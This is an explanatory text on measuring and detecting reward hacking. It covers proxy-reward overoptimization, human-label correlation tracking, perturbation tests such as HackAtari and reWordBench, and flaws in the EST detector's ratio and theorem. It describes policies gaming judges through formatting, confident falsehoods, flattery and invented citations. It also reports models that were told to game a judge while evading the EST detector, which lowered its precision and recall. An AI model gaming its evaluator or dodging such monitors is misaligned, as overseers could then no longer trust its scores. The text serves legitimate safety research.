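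Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples per prompt. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 samples, and the formula predicted the results well. This is much stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size.

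They link α and β to different kinds of error. If a proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected share of any proxy gain that is real is

Var(gold) / [Var(gold) + Var(noise)]

With equal variances, half of the gain is real. Noise like this slows improvement but never reverses it, as with the evenly spread errors in the best-of-n example above, so it can't explain the fall in the gold score. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to answers unlike the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better because this was true of every answer in training.

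The experiment also implies that a distance alarm whose limit was set using best-of-n samples would be too strict for RL. RL used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, and it also needed more KL before the gold score fell. In the RL runs, a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

### A larger gold model and more comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of training data affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. For M comparisons and a KL of at most K, they prove that the gain in true score can't exceed

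σ × √(2 × min[K, ln(1 + 2pM)])

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true score, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. For large N, the best of N independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. A KL of K allows a policy to do about as well as picking the best of e^K answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, so the policy can't do better than picking the best of those. The smaller of e^K and 2pM sets the limit.

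The useful distance from the reference policy therefore grows slowly with data. Ten times as many comparisons allow about 2.3 more units of KL. If pM rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the data limit on the gain rises from 3.9 to 4.45 standard deviations, an increase of 14%.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and found the highest gold score that each proxy could reach. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, and one based on ln M explained 99.0%. These two fits are nearly indistinguishable, but the data rule out growth in proportion to M (57.1%) or √M (80.3%). The pattern persisted when the team added enough random noise to change a third of the preference labels.

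The researchers built idealized policies by selecting from or reweighting a fixed pool of answers, without RL training. They leave tests with trained policies and human preferences to future work.

### Whether people would agree with the gold model

A gold model makes H easy enough to compute that researchers can measure it at every point of a curve. But H is then the gold model's score, and a policy can hack the gold model too. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, since their setup can't detect a mismatch between the gold model's labels and what people want. They also warn that reward models resemble each other, so their results might not carry over to human judges. If the proxy and the gold model both overvalue long answers, padding will raise both scores and look like real improvement.

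High agreement between a proxy and a gold model says surprisingly little about people. Suppose the proxy's correlation with the gold model is 0.9 and the gold model's correlation with human scores is 0.7. The proxy's correlation with human scores must then lie within

0.9 × 0.7 ± √[(1 − 0.9²) × (1 − 0.7²)]

which is anywhere from 0.32 to 0.94. The low end occurs when the two models share errors that people don't make. The RLHF experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues has the same weakness, since its true scores also came from a reward model.

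Gold models are better suited to testing the diagnostics. A researcher could collect thousands of gold scores at every checkpoint, run a correlation tracker on all of them, then rerun it on random subsets of 100, 20 or 4. This would show how often a shortage of labels changes whether the tracker raises an alarm, even if the gold model's scores differ from people's.

### The error from 100 labels and from four

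Without running that experiment, we can estimate the answer from the standard error of a correlation, which for n independent pairs is approximately

SE = (1 − r²) / √(n − 1)

Here it is for the correlations that Akter and colleagues report at the start and end of training with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Correlation | SE with 100 labels | SE with 4 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
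| Difference of 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.40 |

With 100 labels at each checkpoint, the fall is more than three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With four labels, it is little more than half its standard error. The standard-error formula is rough for so few labels, but even under the more accurate z conversion used earlier, a correlation of 0.84 from four labels is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.63 to above 0.99.

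### How unreliable labels lower a correlation

More labels reduce the random error in a correlation, but they don't remove the effect of inconsistent raters. The *reliability* of a set of scores is the share of their variance that reflects real differences and not random disagreement. If the random errors in J and H are independent,

observed r = true r × √(reliability of J × reliability of H)

Averaging several raters makes H more reliable. The table assumes a true correlation of 0.90, a perfectly consistent judge, and human raters with a reliability of 0.50 each.

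| Raters per answer | Reliability of their average | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

A developer who used three raters per answer during calibration and only one afterward would see the correlation drop by 0.14 without any hacking. That is more than the 0.12 drop that set off the alarm for the Llama judge, so the number of raters has to stay the same throughout a run.

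Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of H's reliability corrects for the noise. To estimate a single rater's reliability, a developer can have two people score the same random answers and correlate their scores. The developer needs to repeat the estimate during training, because the same amount of disagreement lowers reliability more when answers become similar in quality. For example, if H has a reliability of 0.75 and the standard deviation of true quality halves, H's reliability falls to 0.43.

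The correction covers only random errors, not mistakes that raters share. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. If raters all fall for the same trick, their scores look reliable because they agree with each other, and they also correlate highly with the scores of the reward model trained on their feedback. Random noise in labels averages out, as the noisy comparisons in the 2026 gold-model study suggest, but adding more raters of the same kind doesn't remove a shared mistake.

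### What the annotators agreed on

Agreement between annotators offers a way to check whether noisier labels explain the lower F1 on language models. Akter and colleagues report it as kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Annotator agreement (κ) was between 0.78 and 0.81 on the four language tasks. If κ is 0.80 and each annotator flags 18% of answers as gamed, two annotators would agree on 94% of answers, compared with 70% by chance. But most of that agreement is about clean answers. When one annotator flags an answer, the other flags it about 84% of the time, so scoring one annotator against another would give an F1 of only 0.84.

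In RL, κ was 0.847, and the same calculation gives an F1 of 0.88. The human benchmarks for RL and language differ by 0.04, which is more than half of the 0.066 gap between the detectors' F1 scores. Label noise could therefore explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it. Agreement in RL also varied by type of hacking, from 0.902 for wireheading to 0.756 for objective misalignment. Agreement on objective misalignment was lower than on any language task, yet the RL detector for it still had an F1 of 0.794.

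These κ values measure annotators' agreement on whether an answer was gamed. The correlation curves depend on how consistently people graded quality. The paper doesn't report this, but we can work out a minimum. An observed correlation can't exceed the square root of H's reliability, so a correlation of 0.84 requires human scores with a reliability of at least 0.71, unless chance or errors that the raters shared with the judge inflated the correlation.

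### 1,200 labels in 320 cells

The language-model study has 320 cells, one for each combination of condition and checkpoint. The 1,200 labels come to 3.75 per cell if spread evenly, so the four-label column above applies if the team used no other human scores.

Akter and colleagues may have had more human scores than that. Their monitoring protocol requires 100 human samples during checkpoints 1 to 5. Following it in every condition would take 3,200 samples, more than the 1,200 they report. After checkpoint 5, the protocol makes human labels optional, with an audit of 50 samples if more than 20% of outputs trigger the detector. Yet the correlation curves continue to checkpoint 10. Akter and colleagues also state that monitoring needs no human labels after the initial calibration, which can't be true of a tracker that compares the judge's scores with human scores.

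The kind of label is unclear too. The paper calls the 1,200 items "response pairs" in one place and "instances" in others. If annotators only chose the better answer in each pair, H would have two possible values. The correlation between bell-shaped judge scores and an evenly split yes-or-no label can't exceed about 0.80, so the reported 0.84 suggests that the team used graded scores. Two case studies include human scores out of ten, but the paper doesn't report how many answers were scored, how many raters contributed to each score, or how many scores went into each point on the curves.

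Collecting 100 labels for every cell would have taken 32,000 labels, or 96,000 individual judgments with three annotators. But if the same 1,200 labels had all come from a single run, each checkpoint would have had 120, enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.84 from one of 0.61.

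## Sensitivity tests: changing the situation to see whether the score survives

A sensitivity test needs no human labels, only the proxy score. The developer changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the color of the bricks in a game or the bullet points in an answer, and measures how far the score moves. The argument for these tests has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Real success survives changes that are irrelevant to the task.
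2. Exploits don't survive such changes.
3. Therefore, a policy whose score collapses was exploiting its evaluator.

Akter and colleagues apply this argument to both simulated agents and language models. If an agent loses its high reward when the simulator's physics change slightly, it was exploiting a bug. Similarly, a language model was exploiting the judge's preference for certain formatting if its answer loses its high score when the format changes.

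The test raises false alarms if real success is sometimes fragile, and it misses exploits if some of them are robust. The conclusion also assumes that any fragile success must be an exploit. But a student who can solve an equation for x and gets stuck when the unknown is called t has learned the method badly, which is different from cheating on the exam.

### Changing a game and running the agent again

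*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado et al., 2017) introduced a simple change of this kind for Atari games, called sticky actions. At each step, with a fixed probability, commonly 25%, the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of taking the new one. An agent that responds to the screen can correct a late move, so its score should barely change, but the score of an agent that has only memorized a sequence of moves should collapse. If each of 20 memorized moves differs from the one before, all 20 are carried out as planned only 0.3% of the time (0.75²⁰).

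Larger changes give very different results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) introduces HackAtari, a library of more than 224 altered versions of Atari games. Because the games' source code is proprietary, the team alters each game by overwriting values in the console's memory while it runs. They tested agents trained on the original games on the altered versions, without further training.

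In Pong, for example, the computer-controlled opponent always follows the ball's height, so an agent can infer that height from the opponent's paddle. The altered version freezes the opponent whenever the ball travels toward the agent. This should make the game easier, since the opponent is often out of position when the ball comes back. The table shows scores before and after this and other changes for agents trained with three common algorithms. Each score is an average over the middle half of the episodes.

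| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent sometimes frozen | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Breakout, all bricks red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

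A Pong score is points won minus points lost, and a game ends at 21 points. The DQN agent therefore went from winning about 21 to 2 to losing about 21 to 6. Earlier researchers had examined a PPO agent for Pong with importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's choices. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agent seemed to be tracking the ball. Only changing the game revealed how much it depended on the opponent.

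The agents trained and played with sticky actions at 25%. Surviving one kind of change is therefore weak evidence that an agent will survive another, especially if it trained with the first kind. Even similar changes can have very different effects. In Breakout, painting the bricks red left the PPO agent's score intact, but painting the paddle and ball red reduced it by 99%.

A change can also alter how many points are available. In a version of StarGunner with stationary enemies, the IMPALA agent's score rose from 166,881 to 878,106. Blüml and colleagues therefore compare each score with that of an agent that presses buttons at random in the same version:

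change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

M and R are the trained and random agents' scores in the original game, and M′ and R′ are their scores in the altered one. A value of −100% means the trained agent now plays no better than the random agent.

### Harder games and human players

A lower score doesn't show that an agent relied on a shortcut if the altered game is harder. Blüml and colleagues therefore focus on simplifications, which they define as changes that don't lower people's scores. They recruited about 130 people online and tested 15 games with one change each. Each participant practiced the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and altered versions for 15 minutes each.

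The human scores rose on 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in BankHeist, where the altered version adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly in MsPacman, where it changes the maze. Participants always played the altered version last, so practice may explain some of the improvement, but it can't explain the contrast with the agents. IMPALA, which generally coped best among the agents that learn directly from the screen, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games.

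Agents that receive a list of objects and their positions instead of the raw image were mostly unaffected by color changes, as expected. They still did badly on many gameplay changes. The most robust agent, which uses decision trees to choose its actions, lost less than 30% of its score on nine of the games.

### Fragile agents that weren't hacking

These results undermine the premise that real success survives irrelevant changes. The purpose of Pong is to win points, so the proxy score J and the true score H are the same, and an agent that wins 21 to 2 has done what its designers wanted without hacking its reward. But the agent had learned a fragile way to win, and its score collapsed when the opponent froze.

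Kangaroo is closer to reward hacking. The player controls a mother kangaroo who must climb to her joey, but she also earns points by punching monkeys and collecting fruit. Blüml and colleagues observe that agents prioritize killing enemies over rescuing the joey. When the enemies were removed, nothing blocked the mother's path to the joey, but the PPO agent scored zero. A sensitivity test flags the agents in both Pong and Kangaroo, although only the Kangaroo agent was neglecting the intended task.

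The false alarms could easily outnumber the correct ones. Akter and colleagues report that experts found hacking in 28.7% of their Atari episodes. Suppose hacking were equally common here and an alarm went off whenever an agent lost more than half its score. The alarm would flag IMPALA on 10 of 15 games, so at most 43% of its alarms could be correct, even if it caught every case. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different games and agents. But it is more direct evidence about perturbing simulators than the RL figures Akter and colleagues give for the Evaluator Stress Test (EST), because those came from detectors that never changed the environment.

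Measuring H would separate the two cases, but a developer who can measure H could have spotted the neglected joey in the original game. Without H, the developer can test for a particular suspected hack. For Kangaroo, they could rescore recordings of ordinary games without the points for punching monkeys. An agent that relies on punching monkeys would lose most of its score, while one that rescues the joey would lose little. The agent never has to play an unfamiliar game, so fragility can't cause the drop in score.

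### Running the policy again or scoring the output again

Recomputing the score of a recorded game is a different experiment from changing the game and letting the agent play. "Perturbation" can refer to either, and most of the published tests on judged text are of the recomputing kind. The developer edits a finished answer and asks the evaluator for another score. Written out, the two measurements are

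Running the policy again: J(π, E) − J(π, E′)

Scoring the output again: J(y) − J(T(y))

where E is the original environment, E′ the changed one, y an answer and T(y) its edited version. The policy π doesn't appear in the second line. If a person had written the same answer, the result would be identical. Editing an answer therefore tests the evaluator, whereas changing a game tests the policy.

Both experiments are possible in both domains:

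| | Run the policy again | Score the same output again |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Freeze the opponent in Pong and play | Recompute a recorded Kangaroo score without points for monkeys |
| Judged text | Change the prompt and generate new answers | Remove the headings from an answer and ask the judge again |

Akter and colleagues conclude that perturbations need "adapting" for language models by comparing changes to physics with changes to format. But only the RL version would run the policy again after the change. The closest counterpart in text would be to change the prompt, for example by asking for plain paragraphs, and let the model write a new answer.

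Such a test is much more informative when it is also run on a reference policy, such as the untuned model. Suppose the request for plain paragraphs lowers the trained model's average grade from 8.2 to 5.5, and the untuned model's from 7.0 to 6.6. Both models lose points because the judge favors formatting, but the trained model loses 2.3 more. Training has therefore made the model's grades more dependent on formatting. As in Pong, this could still be fragility, since the trained model may have lost the ability to write a good paragraph.

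Developers can also use edited answers to learn about the policy if they repeat the test during training. If removing the headings lowers the answers' scores by 0.1 points at the first checkpoint and by 2 points at the tenth, the policy has moved toward answers that depend on the judge's bias. A single measurement of a 2-point drop can't show this, because the untuned model's scores might have dropped just as much.

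### Evaluators that change their minds

Edited answers reveal large weaknesses in evaluators. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of edits to a standard test for reward models. The edits include paraphrasing, typing errors, extra quotation marks and renamed variables in code. Each test item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and a reward model gets it right by scoring the better answer higher.

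In the most revealing edit, Wu and colleagues changed only the format of mathematics solutions. In the original test, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box, and the wrong solution always puts it under a heading. When they swapped the two formats, the accuracy of one leading reward model fell from over 95% to 73%, so it had been getting at least 22% of the pairs right because of the format. A high benchmark score can therefore depend partly on a coincidence that a policy could exploit.

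Wu and colleagues count changes in ranking rather than raw score because a drop in raw score can be reasonable. Ten quotation marks around an answer don't change its meaning, but they are ugly, and a judge could reasonably deduct something for them. If both answers get the marks, the deduction applies equally and the better answer should still win. A test that edits only one answer and looks at its raw score can't distinguish a reasonable deduction from a bias. EST could avoid this problem by editing the trained model's answer and a reference answer in the same way, then checking whether the trained model's answer still wins.

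The team also trained reward models to resist such edits by penalizing differences between the scores they gave an answer and its paraphrase. The table compares an ordinary reward model with the resistant one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Type of item | Ordinary: before → after edits | Resistant: before → after edits |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
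| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The resistant model did slightly worse on the original items but, except on safety, better on the edited ones. Wu and colleagues then used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers. A language-model judge preferred the resistant model's picks, in up to 59% of cases across the team's experiments. This is useful evidence that sensitivity to irrelevant edits makes a reward model select worse answers. The evidence would be stronger with human judges, because the same Llama model wrote the training paraphrases and judged the results.

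A judge that gives every answer a 7 would pass any test that only checks whether scores stay the same. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), an open-source library from the RAND Corporation, therefore checks both that scores stay stable when an edit preserves the meaning and that they change when an edit alters it. In preliminary experiments with four judges on four benchmarks, none was reliable throughout. Changes in formatting, wording and length caused failures.

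Another approach is to infer the evaluator's sensitivities from existing text. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo label the texts in a set of 160,800 comparisons for 19 features, then estimated how much each feature adds to a reward model's score when the others stay constant. Harmlessness, which the developers wanted to reward, added 2.09 points, and eloquence, which they hadn't set out to reward, added 0.81. Eloquent texts may be better in ways that none of the 19 labels capture, so an edit that changes only the eloquence would be stronger evidence that eloquence itself raises the score. In a separate test, the team rewrote texts in a more positive tone, which often made the reward model disagree more with human preferences.

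### The EST ratio

EST combines two kinds of edit in one number. Format edits turn paragraphs into bullet points, remove headings or change other markdown, while keeping the length within 5%. Content edits paraphrase the answer or extract its key information, while keeping the format. Akter and colleagues make five edits of each kind and average the changes in score:

Δ_fmt = J(y) − average J after format edits

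Δ_cnt = J(y) − average J after content edits

G = Δ_fmt / (Δ_fmt + Δ_cnt + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The detector flags an answer when G exceeds a threshold, and Akter and colleagues recommend 0.6. If both sensitivities are positive, a G above 0.6 means that the format edits lowered the answer's score more than 1.5 times as much as the content edits did.

According to the paper, G always lies between 0 and 1. Its own two examples, the clear summary and the repetitive answer mentioned earlier, show otherwise:

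| | Judge's score | Human score | Δ_fmt | Δ_cnt | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, concise summary | 8.1 | 7.9 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Repetitive answer in bullet points | 8.2 | 5.1 | 0.31 | −0.12 | 1.63 |

The verdicts are right in both cases, but a G of 1.63 is outside the stated range. The content sensitivity is negative because the judge rated the paraphrased versions above the original. That negative value reduces the denominator to 0.19, which is smaller than the numerator.

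A slightly more extreme case would reverse the result. If Δ_cnt were −0.35 instead of −0.12, the denominator would be −0.04 and G would be about −7.8, far below the threshold. The answer would then pass the test, even though its score depended just as much on format and its wording was even worse.

Another problem is that G stays the same when both sensitivities change sign. An answer that gains 0.2 from its format and 0.1 from its wording has a G of 0.67, and so does an answer that would score 0.2 higher with a different format and 0.1 higher with different wording. The test flags both answers, although only the first can be benefiting from its format.

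This confusion affects the reported results. In the summarization experiment, Akter and colleagues write that format edits such as adding headings increased scores by 0.23 on average, while paraphrasing lowered them by 0.08. Under their definition, Δ_fmt is −0.23 and G is 1.53, which they interpret as evidence that the models were exploiting format. But if adding headings still raises the score, the policy hadn't yet fully exploited the judge's preference for headings. The result shows that a policy could exploit the judge, but it doesn't establish that this policy did.

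A simple change fixes the signs. Instead of the ratio, the detector can flag an answer when

Δ_fmt > 1.5 × Δ_cnt and Δ_fmt > m

where m is a minimum effect, such as 0.05. When the denominator is positive, the first condition agrees with the old rule. It also flags the repetitive answer however negative its content sensitivity becomes. The minimum excludes answers that lose nothing when their format changes, and those with sensitivities of 0.002 and 0.001, which the ratio would flag although their scores hardly move.

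Content sensitivity has a deeper problem. Akter and colleagues define it as the change in score when content *quality* changes, but a good paraphrase barely changes the quality. An accurate judge should therefore give the paraphrase the same score, which makes Δ_cnt zero and pushes G toward 1 for any answer whose format raises its score even slightly.

### A missing condition in the guarantee

Akter and colleagues also offer a theorem that is meant to connect a high G with answers that the evaluator overrates. If G exceeds a threshold τ, the theorem guarantees that, on average,

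J(y) − H(y) ≥ [τ / (1 − τ)] × Δ_cnt − δ

Here δ is the most that a valid edit can change the true score, which they put at no more than 0.15. The full version subtracts a further allowance for invalid edits that slip through the checks. Writing y′ for the answer after a format edit, the proof goes as follows:

1. If G is above τ, then Δ_fmt is greater than [τ / (1 − τ)] × Δ_cnt.
2. A format edit changes the true score by at most δ, so J(y) − H(y) is at least J(y) − H(y′) − δ.
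3. Adding and subtracting J(y′) turns this into Δ_fmt + [J(y′) − H(y′)] − δ.
4. Replacing Δ_fmt with its minimum from step 1, and leaving out the expression in square brackets, gives the theorem.

Leaving out the bracketed expression is valid only if it isn't negative, so the evaluator must not underrate the edited answer. None of the theorem's assumptions ensures this.

For example, a harsh judge that favors headings might give an excellent answer 0.5 when its true score is 0.9, then 0.3 after someone removes the headings. The edit doesn't change the true score, and the content sensitivity is 0.05. Δ_fmt is therefore 0.2 and G is 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8, well above the threshold of 0.6. According to the theorem, the judge must overrate the answer by at least 1.5 × 0.05 = 0.075, but it underrates the answer by 0.4. Subtracting the full allowance of 0.15 for δ lowers the guaranteed minimum to −0.075,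 which is still above the actual value of −0.4.

The clear summary in the paper's own example shows that such judges are plausible. If the sensitivities are on a scale from 0 to 1, the format edits lowered the judge's score from 0.81 to 0.73, while the human score should have stayed near 0.79. The judge therefore underrated the edited versions by about 0.06. The theorem doesn't apply to this summary, because its G is low, but the missing condition can still fail in practice.

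Adding the condition would make the theorem correct, but checking that condition requires human scores for the edited answers. Sensitivity tests are appealing mainly because they need no new labels, and the guarantee would now require them.

The corrected theorem would also give its weakest guarantee in the most obvious cases. For the repetitive answer, Δ_cnt is −0.12, so the guarantee is 1.5 × (−0.12) − 0.15 = −0.33, which allows the judge to have underrated the answer by a third of the scale. Stopping at step 3 gives a much better bound. If the judge doesn't underrate the edited answer, it must have overrated the original by at least 0.31 − 0.15 = 0.16, and the actual difference between the judge and the human raters was 0.31. The format sensitivity itself is the useful quantity here, because converting it into content sensitivity loses most of the information.

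### What EST adds to the other detectors

These flaws don't prevent EST from working as an empirical detector. Akter and colleagues removed each part of their language-model system in turn and measured the F1 on the 1,200 labeled answers:

| Configuration | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three detectors | 71.7% | 75.2% | 0.734 |
| Without content edits | 70.4% | 73.1% | 0.717 |
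| Without format edits | 67.8% | 71.5% | 0.696 |
| Without EST | 68.1% | 70.8% | 0.694 |

If about 215 of the answers were gamed, adding EST caught roughly nine more of them and avoided about seven false alarms. The gain is modest, and the full system's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.03 across training seeds. Nearly all the gain comes from the format edits, since removing them hurts performance almost as much as removing all of EST.

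The paper calls EST the most important of the three detectors, which fits the F1 losses given earlier. But elsewhere it lists the loss from removing correlation tracking as 4.2 points instead of 2.8, which would make correlation tracking more important than EST.

EST does more than count formatting. A detector based only on bullet points and headings had an F1 of 0.565. Akter and colleagues also tested EST with three kinds of edit not used in development: switching between formal and casual language, reordering sentences, and adding or removing words such as "however". EST had an F1 of 0.709 with the threshold unchanged. It therefore responds to more than one quirk of one judge, although all these edits change only the surface of the text.

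Telling the judge to watch for gaming helped more than EST did, cutting the share of gamed answers from 19.2% to 12.4%. Combining the instructed judge with EST raised F1 to 0.789.

### Exploits that survive the edits

The premise that exploits don't survive irrelevant changes fails for any exploit in the content of an answer. A made-up court case is just as made up in a paragraph as in a bullet point, and a judge who believed it before will probably believe it again. Akter and colleagues tested this by constructing 150 examples each of confident falsehoods, flattering agreement with the user, and invented citations. Three annotators checked the examples. The table shows the share that each detector caught:

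| Type of gaming | EST | Correlation tracking | All detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 76.4% | 48.2% | 79.1% |
| Confident falsehoods | 14.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Flattery | 11.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
| Invented citations | 18.3% | 71.4% | 74.6% |

EST flags about 6% of clean answers, so a recall of 12% to 18% is little better than its false-alarm rate. A low G therefore suggests only that the judge's score doesn't depend mainly on formatting, and is no evidence that the answer is true.

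Correlation tracking does much better on these exploits because it uses human scores, but it can catch an invented citation only if the raters look it up or otherwise notice that something is wrong. These examples were known fakes, so recall may be lower than 67% to 71% in ordinary monitoring.

Even format exploits can become more robust if the model learns about the test. Akter and colleagues described EST to models during training and told them to keep gaming the judge while holding their scores stable under the edits. EST's precision fell from 74.2% to 65.9% and its recall from 78.6% to 68.7%. Penalizing answers for a high G creates a similar incentive without telling the model anything, because G becomes part of the score that training optimizes.

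EST checks whether scores change when they shouldn't. Content exploits call for the opposite test, because a judge that can't recognize a fake citation won't lower the score for one. A developer can take answers with correct citations, replace each citation with an invented one, and have the judge score them again. If the scores hardly fall, the judge isn't checking citations. The developer doesn't need human graders to know which version is worse, because the errors were inserted deliberately. This test still examines only the evaluator, so someone has to read the policy's own answers to find out whether it has started inventing citations.

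## What makes a perturbation valid, and why each domain needs its own

Replacing real citations with invented ones is a fair test of a judge because the developer knows that the replacement makes the answer worse. Most sensitivity tests depend on the opposite claim, that an edit leaves the quality unchanged, and that is harder to establish. A perturbation is a valid test for a suspected exploit if it meets two conditions:

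1. It changes the feature that the policy may be exploiting.
2. It leaves the true score as it was.

Repainting the targets in CoastRunners would leave the exploit intact, because the boat could still circle them for points, so a test that relied on this change would miss policies that exploit the reward. Blocking the course would change the true score, because no boat could finish, and the test would wrongly flag policies that don't exploit the reward.

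### The exact condition

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn the idea of an irrelevant change into a definition. Let Z be the feature that shouldn't matter, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed fixed. A scoring function f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

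except on inputs that have zero probability of occurring. If X is an answer and Z is its formatting, an invariant judge gives the same score to the bulleted version and the plain one.

A sensitivity test checks whether the proxy score J satisfies this equation. The result is informative only if the true score H satisfies it too, which is the second condition above. Veitch and colleagues draw the same distinction between the label a program predicts and the true label. In one of their examples, a program predicts how many "helpful" votes a product review will get, and its prediction changes when someone edits "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!". The change may be justified, because enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which really are more helpful, so enthusiasm can affect the true label too. Veitch and colleagues let the analyst decide which effects count as spurious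 in a given application.

Ordinary data can't show whether a judge is invariant, because each answer exists in only one version. Comparing averages between groups can mislead, because the right comparison depends on what caused what in the data. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many. Say 80% of the horror reviews and 40% of the romantic-comedy reviews give five stars, and the rest give two. A program that reads every reviewer's opinion perfectly would predict an average of 4.4 stars for horror and 3.2 for romantic comedies, so it would seem to favor horror even though genre has no influence on it. Comparing reviews with the same true rating would show no such difference.

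For the product reviews, the overall averages can be the right comparison. In these reviews, the text causes the votes, and a third factor may affect both. For example, book buyers might write more cheerfully and vote more generously. Veitch and colleagues warn that a method designed for one causal structure may fail on another, so a developer can't assume that a check built for one domain will work in the next.

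In a simulator, a developer can produce the exact pair that the definition describes by starting two runs from the same state with the same random seed and changing a single parameter in one of them. For text, a person or another model has to write the second version.

### Changing gravity can change the task

Akter and colleagues say that perturbations in RL should change physics parameters, boundary conditions and noise in the agent's observations, and that "physics bounds" determine which changes are valid. They give no values for these bounds and no pass rates or false-alarm rates, which is consistent with their RL results not including any perturbation test.

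Bounds are easy to apply because physical parameters are numbers. A developer can lower gravity by exactly 5%, repeat the change on another robot, and reject values that no planet has. But a realistic value can still change the task. A body passing over a stiff leg moves along an arc, and gravity can hold it on that arc only up to a speed of √(g × L), where g is gravitational acceleration and L is leg length. For a leg of 0.9 meters, the limit is 3.0 meters per second on Earth and 1.2 on the Moon. A robot that learned to walk at 2 meters per second on Earth without reward hacking still can't walk that fast on the Moon. Lowering gravity by 5% reduces the limit by only 2.5%, so a small change is much safer.

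Even then, a policy may fail under a new value of gravity because it was trained on only one. To find out whether the task has become harder, the developer can train a new agent under the changed gravity. If the new agent reaches the old true score, the task is still possible, and the tested policy's failure must come from the policy itself. The cause could still be either fragility or hacking, and limiting the range of gravity values cannot show which.

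### When formatting is part of the answer

Text has no equivalent of a 5% change. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out that two images can differ and still look identical to a person, while two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable. The developer therefore has to decide which visible differences matter, and the decision depends on the request:

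- If the user asked for five bullet points, an answer in paragraphs is worse, even if it contains the same facts.
- In Python, indentation determines what the program does. Take a function that adds up the numbers 2, 3 and 4 in a loop. With the return line after the loop it gives 9, but with the same line indented into the loop it gives 2.
- A table comparing four phones on six features lets the reader find one value quickly. The same 24 values in sentences do not.
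- A heading helps someone who needs only one part of a long answer, but it adds nothing to an answer of two sentences.

Akter and colleagues cite useful headers as a reason their detector did slightly worse on instruction following (F1 of 0.743) than on summaries (0.763) when GPT-4 was the judge. The explanation is sensible, but the 0.02 gap is too small to support it, since F1 varied by about 0.03 between training seeds.

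An edit that preserves a text's meaning can still change the right score. Morris and colleagues give the example of a program that classifies text as Modern English or Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning of the sentence but changes the correct answer.

### Where a proof replaces the audit

RL has one kind of change whose validity follows from a theorem: the potential-based reward shaping mentioned earlier in connection with CoastRunners. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that extra points added to guide learning leave the best policy unchanged if they have the form

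F(s, a, s′) = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s and s′ are the states before and after action a, γ is the discount factor, and Φ is a *potential*, a value that the designer assigns to each state. Adding up the discounted extra points over an episode of T steps cancels every potential except those at the two ends:

total = γᵀ × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, the extra points add up to −Φ(first state). This total is the same for every policy, so it can't change how policies rank. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) restates that the potential must be zero at the end of finite episodes. Otherwise, an agent could gain by ending its episode in a high-potential state.

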